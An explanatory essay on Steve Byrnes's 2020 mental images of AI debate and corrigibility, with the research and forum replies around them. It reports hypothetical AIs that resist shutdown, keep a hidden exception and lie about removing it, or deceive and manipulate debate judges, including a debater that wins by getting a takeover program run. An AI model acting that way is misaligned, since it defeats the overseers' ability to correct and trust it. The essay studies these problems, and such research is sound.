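# Steve Byrnes's three mental images of AGI debate and corrigibility

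## The post and the two proposals it discusses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and act across domains at least as well as people do. Nobody could check all the work of such a system unaided, and a system that people cannot check may have goals they never intended. Researchers have proposed several ways to address this problem, including debate and corrigibility. Debate is a training method in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a judge picks the winner. Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction from the people it answers to and to help them carry it out. In 2020 Steve Byrnes published a short post on the forum LessWrong with three mental images for thinking about these two ideas.

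Byrnes is a physicist by training who now works on AGI safety as a Research Fellow at Astera, focusing on brain algorithms. In 2020 Byrnes worked as a physicist at Draper, a nonprofit laboratory in the Boston area, and began working on AGI safety as a job in March 2021. Byrnes's later work is mostly about brain-like AGI, a hypothetical kind of AGI that would learn and form its motives on principles like those of the human brain. Byrnes wrote the post after 3 July 2020, when Vojtech Kovarik published *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, which Byrnes cites as recent.

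Byrnes opens by warning that he has not followed the discussion closely, may well be missing things, and cannot tell whether the three images help or mislead. On rereading the draft, he noticed that he sounded like a big sceptic, so he added that he was actually "withholding judgment until I read more and think more". He asked readers to picture him as a "newbie trying to learn" and hoped that writing his thoughts down and getting feedback would help.

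In the first image, two debating AGIs are like giant rocket engines set nose to nose. Their thrusts almost cancel, so a person on water-skis can ride the small difference gently to shore. In the second, debate is a larger version of what people already do when they think a question over, such as trying alternately to prove and disprove a conjecture. In the third, a corrigible AI sits at a point in a million-dimensional space, and the question is whether it would return to corrigibility after drifting along any of those dimensions.

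### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, introduced the debate proposal. It starts with how people teach AI systems what they want. A person can demonstrate some tasks for the AI to imitate. Other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, are ones the person can't perform but can still judge, and the AI can learn from those judgments. For some tasks the person can do neither, because the behaviour is too hard to follow or the answer has a flaw too subtle to spot. A second AI might point out the flaw, but its criticism could also be flawed, and so could the reply to that criticism. In debate, the two sides therefore keep answering each other until the person has enough information to decide.

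In its simplest form the game runs as follows.

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer.
3. The agents take turns making statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent said the most useful true thing.
5. Training rewards each agent for winning and for nothing else. The game is zero-sum: whatever one agent gains, the other loses.

After training, users can stop after the second step and take the answer. The arguments matter mainly during training, when they determine which opening answers win.

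Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. One agent, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. Bali is warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one agent sees no further statement that could change the judge's mind. Switching from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through would have lost Alice the game, because Bali had already beaten Alaska. This rule makes sense for agents at the end of training, which should open with the best answer available, though it would seem perverse to two people planning a trip.

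The rule also keeps debates short. The full case for an answer is a tree of every argument, counterargument and reply, which is too large for a person to read. A debate follows a single path down the tree. If both agents are strong, each steers towards the branch that suits it best, so the outcome of that path is evidence about the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare this with Go, where a novice who could never assess an expert's move can still count the score at the end of a game between two experts.

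Kovarik uses an example to explain why the game should be zero-sum. A debater notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in the opponent's proposal. Mentioning it would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 per cent but carry a 10 per cent chance of confusing the judge. If confusing the judge leads to a draw, the debater mentions the flaw. If well-meaning designers have made both sides lose an inconclusive debate, the debater does better to keep quiet, and the judge never hears of the flaw.

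All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Where the claim holds, they hope that at equilibrium, when neither agent can do better by changing only its own strategy, both will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that self-play, the method by which programs mastered Go by playing against themselves, can get close to that equilibrium and produce agents about as capable as those trained with no safety measures. They say that whether the claim is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

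The theoretical support for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Suppose the human judge is an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The problems that such an algorithm can solve alone form the class P. If one powerful AI supplies an answer x to a question q, along with supporting evidence, and H only has to check it, the problem becomes whether some x makes H(q, x) true. This gives the class NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check even if they are hard to find. If a second AI can then reply with any y, the problem becomes whether some x makes H(q, x, y) true for every y. Each further round adds another layer of this kind. When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge of a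 debate with optimal play can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. PSPACE contains all of NP, and complexity theorists generally believe it is larger.

Counting prime numbers shows how such a weak judge can settle a hard question. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, Bob picks again, and they continue until a single number remains. The judge only has to add, subtract, and test one number for primality. If Bob plays well, Alice's best move is to give the true total at the start. Irving and colleagues treat such results only as analogies, since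 they do not expect any practical learning system to solve every problem in PSPACE. They conclude that the judge's weakness need not, in principle, limit what a debate can settle.

Irving and colleagues also ran one small experiment, now mainly of historical interest. Language models in 2018 were too weak to argue, so the experiment gave the debaters knowledge that the judge lacked instead of greater ability, according to OpenAI's announcement, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018). The judge was an image classifier trained to guess a handwritten digit from six of its non-black pixels. Two agents saw the whole image, committed in advance to different digits, one true and one false, and took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time on six random pixels and 88.9% of the time on six chosen by the debaters, even though half of those came from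 an agent trying to deceive it. With four pixels, Irving and colleagues report, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The successful lies clustered on 8 and 9. OpenAI suggests this may be because the way to show that a digit is not an 8 would be to reveal a black pixel where an 8 has white, and the rules did not let the debaters reveal black pixels.

OpenAI listed the proposal's limits alongside these results. Self-play might never reach optimal play, debate uses more computation than training an AI to answer directly, and people might be poor judges because they lack the ability or believe what they want to believe. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute has since built a research agenda on debate, set out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*.

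### Two senses of corrigibility

The older sense comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced corrigibility as a new problem area that October, and the paper appeared at a workshop in January 2015. It starts from the problem that an agent that maximises a utility function U, a numerical score for outcomes, has a reason to stop anyone from changing U. If its programmers meant to give it a different function and try to correct the mistake, the agent will judge the change by U and rate it badly. The agent has this incentive even if it understands perfectly what the programmers intended. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, therefore call an agent corrigible if it "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction", with four requirements. The agent lets its programmers alter it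 or turn it off, and preferably helps. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the breakage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

The difficulty arises even in the simplest case, a shutdown button. Soares and colleagues give the agent two utility functions. One applies if nobody presses the button, and is the programmers' first attempt at stating their goals. The other applies if somebody does, and assigns a fixed value to shutting down. If that value is too low, the agent gains by preventing the press, even if this sets back its ordinary work. If it is too high, the agent gains by getting the button pressed, and might deliberately cause harm to alarm the programmers into pressing it. In a toy model, one can set the value so that both situations are worth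 the same to the agent. But Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all their requirements, including that any successor the agent builds must also obey the button.

*Corrigibility* also argues against adding penalties for deception to an agent that already has reasons to deceive, because the agent would search for ways of misleading people that the penalty failed to cover. It compares this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. The goal is instead to build an agent that has no incentive to deceive.

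Paul Christiano, who wrote the debate proposal with two co-authors, uses the word "corrigibility" more broadly, so that obeying an off-switch is only a small part of it. In a post also called *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) applies it to an AI that helps its users find out whether they built the right AI and correct their mistakes, keeps them informed, helps them make better decisions and stay in effective control of resources, and ensures that their AI systems continue to do all this.

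Christiano also proposes a different mechanism. His "act-based" agents follow the short-term preferences of the overseer, the person the AI answers to. One example is an approval-directed agent, which judges each possible action by how happy the overseer would be if it took that action. Such an agent turns off when someone presses the button because the overseer wants it to, so it doesn't need finely balanced incentives. Christiano contrasts it with an agent that pursues the overseer's long-term values and accepts correction only as a means to that end. If that agent has the values even slightly wrong, it and the overseer become adversaries.

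### The basin argument

Christiano uses corrigibility in this second sense when he claims that it marks out "a broad basin of attraction". He means that a roughly corrigible AI will tend to become more corrigible, as a ball released anywhere inside a bowl rolls towards the bottom.

1. In general, an agent prefers to build successors that share its own preferences. If it has taken on a distorted version of what its overseer wants, the distortion will persist in the successors, and may grow.
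2. A corrigible agent prefers to build successors that share the *overseer's* preferences.
3. It may know those preferences only approximately. Even so, it knows that the overseer would like the approximation to get better.
4. It therefore helps to improve the approximation, both in itself and in the systems it helps to design.
5. A whole neighbourhood of imperfect starting points thus leads towards the same result, and designers need only get close enough.

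Christiano argues that the third step does not require a very accurate model of people, because an AI can predict without one that they want the off button to work and do not want to hear lies. He also expects such predictions to improve as AI becomes more capable. His earlier essay *Act based agents* makes the same point with a different image: the right behaviour lies within a "massive crater" of behaviours that are good enough, such as asking the user what to do, and all of them lead to the same place in the end. By 2017 the contrast was between an AI on a balance beam, where any slip could send it over the edge, and one walking along the bottom of a ravine.

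Christiano calls this a simplification. Some small changes would undoubtedly tip an agent off the beam, so designers must build agents whose *likely* successors stay in the part of the landscape that resembles a ravine. An AI that learned to be corrigible could also fail in situations unlike its training, and Christiano looks to other methods to guard against that.

A later essay, *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, says the older idea has no such basin. In MIRI's approach, the designers have to ensure in advance that the AI will keep recognizing that it may be flawed. They can then correct everything else by trial and error, whereas Christiano's approach allows corrigibility itself to start out imperfect.

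Christiano needs the basin for another proposal, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), which Ajeya Cotra summarises in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. In the amplification step, a person works with many copies of an AI assistant to make better decisions than the person could make alone. In the distillation step, a new AI learns to reproduce their joint results quickly. The new AI becomes the assistant for the next round, and the two steps repeat. The aim is to reach abilities well beyond any human's while each AI stays faithful to what the person wants.

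Small errors might build up over many such rounds. Christiano answers that the system will keep trying to correct any drift in its values unless the drift is large enough to destroy corrigibility itself. In an early forum comment, written before the post, Byrnes mentioned Christiano's basin and added, "I don't understand the argument, or else I don't believe it."

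## Two images of debate: opposed rocket engines and an argument inside one head

Byrnes came up with both images of debate to get past the same discomfort. If two AGIs argue opposite sides of a question, one is arguing for something false, and it may know that. This had always struck him as "really weird", and he wondered why we wouldn't program the AGIs to work out the right answer and explain it.

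The puzzle depends partly on the version of debate. In Irving and colleagues' game, each agent picks its own answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. In many later experiments, researchers assign each debater an answer, so one has to argue for a falsehood. Byrnes had this second version in mind.

### The rocket engines

Byrnes imagines someone stranded on an island in the middle of a small mountain lake after beavers ate their rowing boat. The shore is 300 metres away, too far to swim. The island has a 100,000 kg rocket engine, but its steering is coarse and slow, and it has no throttle. Once lit, it burns until the fuel runs out, by which time it is usually in outer space. Byrnes's solution is to copy the engine, mount the two almost exactly nose to nose in a frame, and light both at once. They push against each other and stay in place. A small steering adjustment then creates a slight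 imbalance towards the shore, and the castaway water-skis across.

The engine stands for an AGI too powerful to control directly, the copy for its opponent, and the frame for the zero-sum reward. As Byrnes understood the proposal, two AGIs with equal power and opposite goals would keep each other in check, however powerful they were. The slight imbalance is whatever tips the judge towards one side. The image differs from the proposal in that the castaway can see the shore and steer for it, whereas the judge of a debate doesn't know the answer, so the imbalance has to come from the truth itself.

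The arrangement is also delicate. Byrnes worried that the engines might not point in exactly opposite directions or push equally hard. If, for illustration, each engine pushed with 1,000 tonnes of force, a 1% mismatch would leave ten tonnes of thrust, far more than anyone could ski behind. As he saw it, the hope was that arguing for the truth would help a debater more than any such mismatch could hurt it. He thought this was possible but not certain.

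### Whether the goals are exactly opposed

Kovarik's example of a hard-to-explain flaw shows how a small change in the rules can tilt the engines. Suppose, for illustration, that a debater starts with an even chance of winning. Mentioning the flaw raises this to 55% if the judge follows the argument, but there is a 10% chance that it confuses the judge. If confusion leads to a draw, worth half a win, the debater's expected score from mentioning the flaw is 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545, which is higher than the 0.5 from staying silent. If both sides lose when the judge is confused, the expected score is 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495, so the debater does better by staying silent.

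The two rewards always add up to one under the first rule but can add up to zero under the second, so both debaters have a reason to go easy on each other to avoid that outcome. Kovarik expected a similar problem with a rule that rewards both sides when both make good proposals, even though either rule would probably improve a discussion between people.

Even two AIs with exactly opposite goals can cooperate if they hold different beliefs, as a commenter on Kovarik's post pointed out. Kovarik agreed and gave the example of a person who thinks something is chocolate and an enemy who thinks it is poison. Both are happy for the person to eat it. Two debaters who disagree about a fact could likewise both favour some scheme, each expecting to gain from it. Kovarik thought that using copies of one AI would remove most of these cases, and could not see how the copies would diverge during a debate.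 Byrnes's post suggests that they might diverge if one copy happened on an insight that the other lacked.

The same commenter worried about what the debaters would learn to want. In training, a win always involves several events that happen together, such as a finger pressing a button and a current flowing in a wire. One debater might learn to want a finger near the button, and the other no current in the wire. These goals conflict in every training debate, but the AIs could satisfy both by persuading the judge to cut the wire and then press the button. Kovarik replied that a single advanced AI could pose a similar problem, and that designers should solve it separately from debate.

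Michael Cohen (2020), in *The “AI Debate” Debate*, raised the more basic objection that a debater could win by fooling the operator into running a program that seizes control of the world and then declares that debater the winner. Cohen pictures two equally matched basketball players shooting from opposite ends of the three-point line, each trying to score first. A basket stands for a takeover, and it hardly matters to the people involved which debater manages it, so safety depends on the two balls colliding above the hoop every time. If scoring isn't too hard, Cohen expects that somebody will score. This is a serious challenge to the rocket image, in which opposed thrusts cancel for as long as the engines burn, because a takeover has to succeed only once.

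Cohen's remedy is to seal the human moderator in a box and end the debate when the moderator leaves, so that no code can run until the result is settled. Paul Christiano replied in the comments that if an AI could easily kill people to win a debate, somebody else's AI would probably have killed them already for their money. Cohen thought the leading projects might be months ahead of everyone else, which would give such precautions time to matter. In 2021, Byrnes took up a related worry about debaters' motives.

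### Whether truth outweighs a difference in skill

Running the same source code on both sides helps balance the engines, but Byrnes doubted it would balance them perfectly. An AGI might argue better for a claim than against it for reasons unrelated to whether the claim is true, such as what it happens to know or which kinds of argument it is good at. Kovarik added that even equal skill might not be enough, because some false claims may be easier to argue for than against, and some ways of manipulating a person may be easier to carry out than to prevent. An earlier theoretical paper, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), had already warned that misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer. It studied simplified debates in which debaters can only make statements about elementary features of the world.

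The Elo scale, which chess players use to rate one another, makes it possible to compare truth and skill. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

If, for illustration, defending the truth is worth 100 points, the honest side wins about 64% of debates between equally skilled debaters. If the dishonest side has a 150-point edge in skill, the honest side is 50 points behind overall and wins only about 43% of debates, so a judge would be right more often by believing the loser.

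*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) measured both quantities. The debaters had read a science-fiction story, and a judge who had not read it had to answer a question about it. In a tournament of 20 debaters built from four language models, debaters earned higher ratings when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. When copies of the same model debated each other, AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help.

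The same experiments also tested "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, while the judge asks questions. Judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as pairs of opposed debaters became more persuasive. This result suits the rocket image well, since a lone consultant acts like a single engine pushing the judge off course.

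However, the debaters had a tool that marked genuine quotations from the story. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without it, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. When human judges got a debate wrong, the most common reason was that the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

Truth seems to have a smaller advantage when the judge has no such evidence. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true and a false statement, with three short turns each. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while judges who questioned a single consultant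 did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The gain from debate is statistically significant, but about half of it only brought the judges up to the 50% expected from guessing.

Weaker AI judges benefited less reliably. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

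Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a partial explanation for such mixed results. They tested a form of debate in which one AI proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem and a second AI, the critic, says whether it is right. The judge saw the problem and the solution, so no evidence was hidden. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. Where it helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

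None of these results shows what happens when one debater is more skilled than the other. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had tested this a year earlier in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, by having four models debate one another on 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. OpenAI's o3 scored +110.7 Elo points and Claude Sonnet 4 scored +12.9, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell below zero. The questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment measured the debaters' skill but not whether what they argued was true.

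When the same model argues both sides, the true side's win rate can be converted into an advantage in Elo points. The 88% that Khan and colleagues found with human judges corresponds to about 350 points, and the 57.6% from 2026 to about 53. With a 350-point advantage, an honest debater could face an opponent 98 points more skilled, the gap between o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, and still win about four debates in five. With a 53-point advantage, the same debater would win only 44%. The experiments used different judges and questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Byrnes's hope may hold when a judge can verify the evidence and fail when the judge has only the arguments.

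Using copies of one model would remove the gap between models, but Carro and colleagues found an imbalance that would remain. They recorded each model's opinions before the debates, and all four models were more persuasive when arguing for what they already believed. They take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Yet the advantage goes to the side the model believes, whether or not it is true. Two copies of a model share its mistakes, so when the model believes a wrong answer, the engine pushing toward that answer would be the stronger one.

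In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested debates between models of unequal ability. They used 620 hard exam questions with known answers, on which two models had disagreed and exactly one was right. Weak AI judges who read a debate between the two picked the right answer only 49.2% of the time. Always siding with the stronger model of each pair would have been right about 65% of the time.

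Rhetoric can unbalance a debate as well. In October 2026, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one AI-written debate about a detective story and choose between the real culprit and an innocent suspect. There were 68 debates based on four stories. In 64 of them, one side used a tactic aimed at a known bias:

- returning to facts that the reader had met early on, to anchor the reader's judgment;
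- slipping in logical fallacies;
- using professional-sounding jargon;
- arguing at greater length.

On average, these tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. Starting from even odds, this equals about 60 Elo points, slightly more than the advantage of truth in the 2026 experiment with Claude Opus 4.5. No single tactic had a statistically significant effect. Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side was using a tactic, and they chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

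Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the tactic had already swayed at least one AI judge, which made the test more likely to find an effect. They also told the debaters which tactics to use, so the study doesn't show that debaters would discover them in training. Speaking order seemed to matter even more. People were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, but each order appeared in only two of the four stories, so differences between the stories could explain the gap.

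Most of these experiments prompted existing models to debate, whereas the original proposal was to train them to win. The few training studies that Carro and colleagues review have mixed results. Arnesen and colleagues found in 2024 that training debaters against themselves made judges more accurate. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, in which an AI earns reward by exploiting flaws in how people or programs measure success. The same year, Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

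### The argument inside one head

Byrnes's second image makes debate seem less strange by comparing it to ordinary thinking. A mathematician may alternate between trying to prove a conjecture and trying to disprove it. Each place where the proof gets stuck gives a hint about how a disproof might go, and vice versa. A chess player imagines a move and then the opponent's best reply. Someone with an idea for a gadget alternates between looking for problems in the design and trying to solve them. In each case, it is as if two "subagents" were arguing inside one head, and debate turns them into two separate AIs.

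Byrnes then gave three reasons to doubt his own picture. The first was that little of his thinking seemed to work this way. When he noticed he was confused about a related topic and read up on it, played with ideas, or looked for patterns, it did not feel like an argument between two sides.

The second is that when he did argue with himself, much of the benefit came from the two sides helping each other. Each looked for insights the other could use and had access to the other's half-formed ideas and mental pictures.

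Finally, Byrnes asked how a debating AGI finds the best arguments for its side. It would seem to need to deliberate well. In that case, why not have one AGI deliberate on the original question? And if it can't deliberate well, does each debater have to run smaller debates inside itself, with those debaters doing the same?

One commenter replied that this was an arbitrary implementation detail, and that a merit of debate is that the computer, not the designer, works out how to deliberate. This answers the worry about debates within debates, since training rewards a debater for winning, however it finds its arguments. It doesn't explain why people shouldn't just ask one AGI. In the rocket engine image, the reason is that an AGI may deliberate very well and still not report its conclusion honestly, and its opponent is there to expose it.

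Another commenter thought that the second image portrayed AIs as too much like people, and that the puzzle about false advocacy was misconceived. The commenter argued that an AI with goals of its own will answer any question with the reply that best serves those goals. If so, a debater arguing for the truth and one arguing for a lie both do so because they expect to gain by it. A person trying to prove and disprove a conjecture, by contrast, wants to know whether it is true.

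That difference puts the two images in conflict. The inner argument works because both sides share what they find. In a zero-sum debate, a debater that gives its opponent a useful idea hurts its own chances. Khan and colleagues gave each debater a scratchpad that no other player could read. Training a single model to play both sides might reduce the conflict, because the model can use what it learns in one role when it plays the other in later debates. But within any one debate, each side still has a reason to withhold its best ideas until they help it win.

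Jiang and colleagues tested an alternative to debate in which two models work together to find the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on. After each exchange, either model may adopt the other's answer. Judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method, compared with 49.2% for debate on the same questions. The advantage over debate was largest for the weakest judges. Stronger judges did slightly better with debate, apparently because they could learn from the conflict itself.

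However, the cooperating models nearly always ended in agreement, sometimes on the wrong answer, and one of the AI judges accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. A judge that does this is hardly checking anything, so the result is only as reliable as the two models. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are generally honest, whereas the image of opposed rocket engines is meant for cases where nobody can assume that.

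The critic that Elasky and colleagues tested falls between the two images. It can agree with the proposer, and both can win or both can lose, so the game isn't zero-sum, but the judge still has a claim to check. Removing the rebuttals, and with them the back-and-forth that Byrnes recognised from his own thinking, made no measurable difference to the judge's accuracy in these tests. A single independent critique provided most of the benefit.

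## Corrigibility as a million conditions that must all hold

Byrnes's third image concerns Christiano's claim that corrigibility is a broad basin of attraction. Byrnes argued against it as follows.

1. A corrigible algorithm X, such as a neural network with a million parameters, is one point in a million-dimensional space of possible algorithms.
2. X may drift away from corrigibility along any of those dimensions.
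3. Corrigibility is a basin of attraction only if something pulls X back from drift along dimension 1, *and* from drift along dimension 2, and so on up to dimension 1,000,000.
4. Each "and" makes the claim less likely, and after a million of them it looks very unlikely indeed.

He added that this intuitive argument might be misleading.

The chance that all the conditions hold depends heavily on how they are related. Suppose each correction is 99.999% reliable and succeeds or fails independently. The chance that all million succeed is 0.99999^1,000,000, or about 0.00005. For even odds overall, each correction could fail no more than about seven times in ten million. If instead a single mechanism makes all the corrections and has a 90% chance of working, the overall chance is 90%, whether there are a thousand dimensions or a million. Any dimensions the mechanism misses would lower that chance.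 If it missed just ten, each with its own independent 90% chance of correction, the overall chance would fall to about 31%.

Byrnes also worried about drift along several dimensions at once. He imagined that a shift along dimension 852 might damage the AI's understanding of what it means for people to want something. A shift along dimension 95,102 might damage its grasp of how people communicate, and one along dimension 150,325 might damage its ability to monitor itself. Even if the AI could recover from each shift alone, it might not recover from all three together.

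A system with two variables shows how this can happen. Let x and y measure how far two parts of an AI have drifted, and let them change at the rates

x′ = −x + 2y
y′ = 2x − y.

If x has drifted but y = 0, then x′ = −x, so x starts to shrink. The same is true of y on its own. But if both have drifted by the same amount, x′ = x and y′ = y, and the drift doubles about every 0.7 units of time. Each fault tends to correct itself but makes the other worse, as poor self-monitoring might let a misunderstanding grow. Even drift in x alone shrinks only at first, because it soon moves y away from zero. The system's eigenvalues are 1 and −3, and a basin would need both to be negative. Byrnes's million conditions are therefore not enough, because a system can start to correct drift along each axis separately and still have no basin.

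### Whether one argument can cover every dimension

Several commenters on the post objected that the conditions aren't independent. One pointed out that similar reasoning would "prove" that valleys don't exist, since the ground at the bottom of a valley has to rise in infinitely many directions. Valleys do exist, because the same geological processes shape all those directions together. One reply was that corrigibility is a point chosen in advance, and a randomly picked latitude and longitude is unlikely to be at the bottom of a valley.

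Another objection was that learning changes an AI in only a limited number of ways, since most possible changes would make it worse at everything. The basin would then need to hold only along the likely directions. Byrnes doubted that these were few, because every insight an AGI might have in its lifetime is a different change to its algorithm. The commenter agreed that there would be many but thought there would be far fewer than the space of possible changes allows, and Byrnes accepted this. With the illustrative figures above, cutting a million independent dimensions to ten thousand would raise the chance that every correction succeeds from 0.00005 to about 90%.

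The same commenter suggested a reason why an AI might resist drift of every kind. You probably wouldn't take a pill that made you slightly more willing to murder people, especially if you expected to be offered more such pills, since each one would make the next easier to accept. A corrigible AI could refuse harmful changes to itself on the same grounds. Byrnes replied that changes don't come labelled like that. He might read an article about a comatose person, start to wonder about the nature of consciousness, and end up thinking murder slightly less bad than before. By then he would not want to go back. (He noted that so far his opposition to murder had been very consistent.)

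The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to the form of the argument. He said that any property can be written as a long conjunction. For example, 1 + 1 = 2 amounts to saying that 1 + 1 is not 3, not 4, and so on. Riskiness can be written this way too. By the same reasoning, if AI systems must be pulled back to riskiness along a million dimensions, it would start to seem that they can't really be risky.

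The commenter Vaniver answered that the arithmetical claims all have essentially the same proof, so adding more of them doesn't make it less likely that they all hold. But the claim "I am the only person who uses the name 'Vaniver'" requires checking everyone else's name separately, and it gets less plausible as the number of people grows. Vaniver thought the dimensions of an algorithm were more like the names, since swapping two weights in a network changes what the network does. Shah replied that Christiano's argument was meant to be a single proof covering every dimension. He was willing to grant that more dimensions make a basin *less* plausible, but not that a million of them make it implausible.

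Byrnes later described the long conjunction as a way to "toss the ball into the other court". His point was that if corrigibility survives a million kinds of drift, there has to be a good reason. This claim is weaker than the one in his post and easier to defend. The number of dimensions doesn't refute Christiano, but it means his mechanism has to work almost without exception.

### What could hold corrigibility in place

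Byrnes assumes by default that when an algorithm changes, whether by learning, reflection or further training, nobody can count on it to keep any particular property. But there is reason to expect some properties to last. Training reduces a quantity called the loss function, and if that quantity measures prediction errors, the model will get better at prediction however many parameters it has. Training can also preserve the pursuit of goals, because it can measure whether the AI achieves them.

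Byrnes accepted that an AI trained against a perfect "corrigibility-meter" would become and stay corrigible, but he knew of no loss function that corrigibility minimises. Shah suggested that corrigibility might persist because it helps an AI to assist its user effectively. Byrnes answered that a corrigible AI and a deceptive one can take the same actions for different reasons, and an ordinary loss function will score them the same. Scoring them differently would require looking inside the model to work out its motives.

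Without such a meter, Christiano's basin depends on the AI monitoring itself. Byrnes thought the AI had to understand what corrigibility is, want to be corrigible, and know its own workings well enough to stay that way. Drift could damage any of these. A change might go undetected by the AI's self-monitoring, weaken it, or alter what the AI takes "corrigible" to mean. A single mechanism like self-monitoring makes the number of dimensions unimportant, but if it fails, it may stop correcting all of them at once.

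### Staying corrigible and becoming corrigible

Vaniver distinguished two claims in the thread. The first is that a fully corrigible AI will stay corrigible because it will notice and correct any drift. The second, which Christiano's word "broad" refers to, is that a *partly* corrigible AI will help its designers make it fully corrigible. Vaniver found the second claim harder to believe, suspecting that many plausible first attempts at defining "do what we want" would contain flaws that did not correct themselves.

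Shah thought the number of dimensions was irrelevant when the AI chooses its own repairs. Most ways of handling a glass would break it, yet most glasses in a house are intact because the people handling them know what they are doing. Byrnes doubted that even a fully corrigible AI would stay corrigible unless someone first solved the problem of keeping its goals stable as it learns and reflects.

He illustrated his doubt with a story. A corrigible AI wants to do what its overseer wants, and it studies psychology to understand her. It learns how much she cares about her best friend. It reads a book arguing that when she empathises with her friend, a small shadow of the friend exists in her brain. Since the AI tends to adopt its overseer's attitudes, it begins to care about the friend too. It wonders what would happen if the overseer turned against the friend, and resolves to help the overseer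 with everything except hurting the friend. The exception will probably never matter, but the AI is no longer corrigible. If the overseer asks it to remove the exception, it may falsely say that it has.

Byrnes admitted that this story was made up and treated the AI like a person, but he thought the same was true of the case for the basin. Shah thought the story showed goal drift caused by the false belief that the overseer's feelings about her friend would never change, a kind of mistake that an AI with any goal could make. Byrnes disagreed about the cause, arguing that the AI never believes the overseer will always like her friend, because then it would have no reason to make an exception. In his account, the AI's existing instincts combine with new and perhaps accurate information to shift its goals slightly. He agreed that the problem wasn't specific to corrigibility, but he had understood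 the basin to be the proposed solution.

Shah understood the basin differently. He expected an agent to get better at keeping its goals stable as it became more intelligent. A toddler surrounded by buttons that scramble its brain will soon press one, while an adult who knows what the buttons do will leave them alone. Shah took the basin to mean that if an agent could *already* keep its goals stable and was given a definition of corrigibility that was 95% correct, it would help people reach 100%.

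Byrnes had two answers. First, an AI may become smart enough for goal drift to be dangerous before it becomes smart enough to prevent that drift, and making AI more capable doesn't necessarily change that order. Second, he questioned what "95% correct" means. His example was an AI that always wants to do what its supervisor wants, except that it doesn't want to cause the extinction of Amazonian frogs. The exception would almost never come up, so the AI might seem more than 99.9% corrigible. But it would resist any attempt to remove the exception, so perhaps it should count as 0% corrigible. Byrnes accepted that *some* definition of "95% corrigible" would make Shah's claim true, and thought that finding one would be very useful.

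The frog example shows that an almost perfectly obedient AI can still lie outside the basin if its remaining flaw gives it a reason to protect that flaw. Another commenter defended the basin with examples of flaws that create no such reason. A space probe that can be reprogrammed by radio can accept many different programming languages, and the people on the ground can use one to install another. Similarly, if an AI obeys only polite requests, its users can politely ask it to obey all requests. In both cases, people's preferences pull the system back towards the centre of the basin. But if the people on the ground accidentally upload instructions that don't work, the probe will ignore every later signal.

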